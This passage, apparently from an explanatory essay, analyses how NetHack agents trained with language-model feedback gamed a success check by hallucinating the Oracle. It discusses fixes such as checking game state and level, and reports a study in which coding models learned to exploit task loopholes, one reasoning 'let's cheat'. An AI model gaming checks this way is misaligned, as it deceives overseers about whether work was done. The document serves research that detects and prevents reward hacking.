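| Basis for the choice | The best description | The message most likely to show improvement towards the goal |

Neither prompt mentions the Oracle, corpses or hallucination, so a person comparing them would have had no reason to expect different behaviour in the Oracle task. The new wording changed some of the language model's choices, which changed the rewards for messages and therefore what the agents learned. Klissarov and colleagues recommend that safety researchers study this chain of effects. D'Oro concludes that engineers may find it very hard to predict whether such a system will behave as intended.

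The experiment shows that agents trained on this sum don't always learn the trick, but not which words made the difference, because the researchers changed several things at once. They also list the favourite messages for the default prompt but not for the reworded one.

The request to discuss uncertainty is one plausible cause. It may have led Llama 2 to answer None more often, and each such answer brings the rewards for two messages closer together. That could change which messages are above the threshold, and therefore how strongly the agent prefers exploring to fighting or eating. Researchers could test this by changing one phrase at a time and comparing the resulting rewards before training any agents.

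Chance is another possible cause, because an agent has to stumble on the trick before it can learn it. A 30% success rate could mean that every training run succeeded in about 30% of games, or that three of the ten runs nearly always succeeded and the other seven never did. In the second case, five new runs with the same prompt would all miss the trick with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Chance is not an obvious explanation, because it would also have to account for why the agents with the reworded prompt learned the real route, but a small number of runs could not rule it out.

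Klissarov and colleagues published training curves for Motif and the baselines from multiple runs of each task. These could show how evenly the successes with the default prompt were spread across runs. To learn how often rewording the prompt matters, researchers would need to test several rewordings, with many runs of each, on more than one task with a loophole.

In the score task, the rewording made no significant difference, with or without the score as an added reward. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour can earn the reward. An agent can raise its score by fighting, collecting gold or descending, so a small shift in its preferences has little effect on the total. In the Oracle task, success depends on one event, and a small shift may determine which way of causing that event the agent finds first.

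### Repairing the task

The most direct fix is to correct the success check. In Klissarov and colleagues' *oracle-sober* version, the agent succeeds only if its hero stands next to the Oracle and is not hallucinating. They expect that mentioning the task in the language model's prompt would raise the success rate by steering agents into the right branch of the dungeon. The default prompt encourages descending but doesn't indicate which branch to take.

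Excluding hallucination closes the loophole that the researchers knew about. A more general solution is to calculate the reward from the actual state of the game instead of the display. The check could then identify the monster next to the hero regardless of how it looked. The agent could still play from the display alone, since the reward program doesn't have to use the same input.

The designers could also check the hero's location. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the Oracle task with reaching Delphi, because a player must pass through Delphi to win but does not need to interact with the Oracle. The change should also make the task harder to fake, because hallucination changes how monsters look but not which level the hero is on.

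Researchers can't correct a check until someone notices the fault, which the success rate didn't reveal. They can watch successful agents play, as Klissarov and colleagues did, and they can also have the software save the dungeon level with every success. If it had done so here, the many successes on level 1 would have looked suspicious immediately.

Earlier agents had trained on the same task since 2020 without anyone reporting the trick. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that researchers should never assume an environment is free of reward hacks, because a more capable learner may find what weaker ones missed. So researchers need to re-examine even a check that has worked for years whenever the agents improve.

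Testing several prompts can show that an agent's good behaviour depends on small details, but it does not fix the task. The agents with the reworded prompt could still have earned the reward with a hallucinated Oracle, and longer training or a different series of accidents might have led them to do so. D'Oro says he has rough ideas for simple techniques that could solve the problem in NetHack, but he does not describe them in his post.

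### Later results on the Oracle task

ONI is the most relevant later test because Zheng and colleagues kept the Oracle task despite the known hack. Agents given only the task reward failed again. All three versions of ONI did significantly better over five training runs. The classification version matched Motif on the other tasks but not on this one.

There is no record of where the heroes were when they succeeded, so ONI's agents may have used the hack in all, some or none of their successes. They could eat items from the pack, as Motif's could, so nothing obvious prevented the hack. The success rates are therefore evidence that ONI helps agents earn a sparse reward, but not that it helps them reach the Oracle.

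ONI also gave the two rewards very different weights. In its classification version, a helpful message earns a weighted reward of 0.4 the first time it appears. The Oracle is therefore worth as much as 125 such messages, compared with 2,500 in the earlier example from Motif. If the weights affect whether agents hallucinate or descend, a record of where ONI's agents succeeded would be a useful comparison.

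### The conjecture about chat models

Klissarov and colleagues suspect that misalignment by composition may also occur in other systems, such as chat models. D'Oro explains that developers often train these models on human feedback using several rewards that may conflict, such as one for being helpful and another for avoiding harmful answers. He suggests that some combinations could produce misaligned behaviour later, and expects the problem to be more common with powerful agents in open-ended settings. Neither the paper nor the post tests this.

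Unlike the NetHack agent, a chat model is already competent before this training begins, so it may be able to find a loophole in a single reward without a second reward to teach it new skills. If the simpler explanation of the Oracle result is right, researchers should see reward hacking in chat models trained on one faulty reward alone.

Some recent experiments with language models fit that prediction. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that had loopholes. Both models reliably learned to exploit them, and kept exploiting loopholes in new tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

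This supports the idea that a capable model will learn to use a loophole, but it does not test the conjecture about combined rewards. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on each reward separately and on the sum. The copies trained on one reward would also have to be good at their tasks, or incompetence might again explain their good behaviour.
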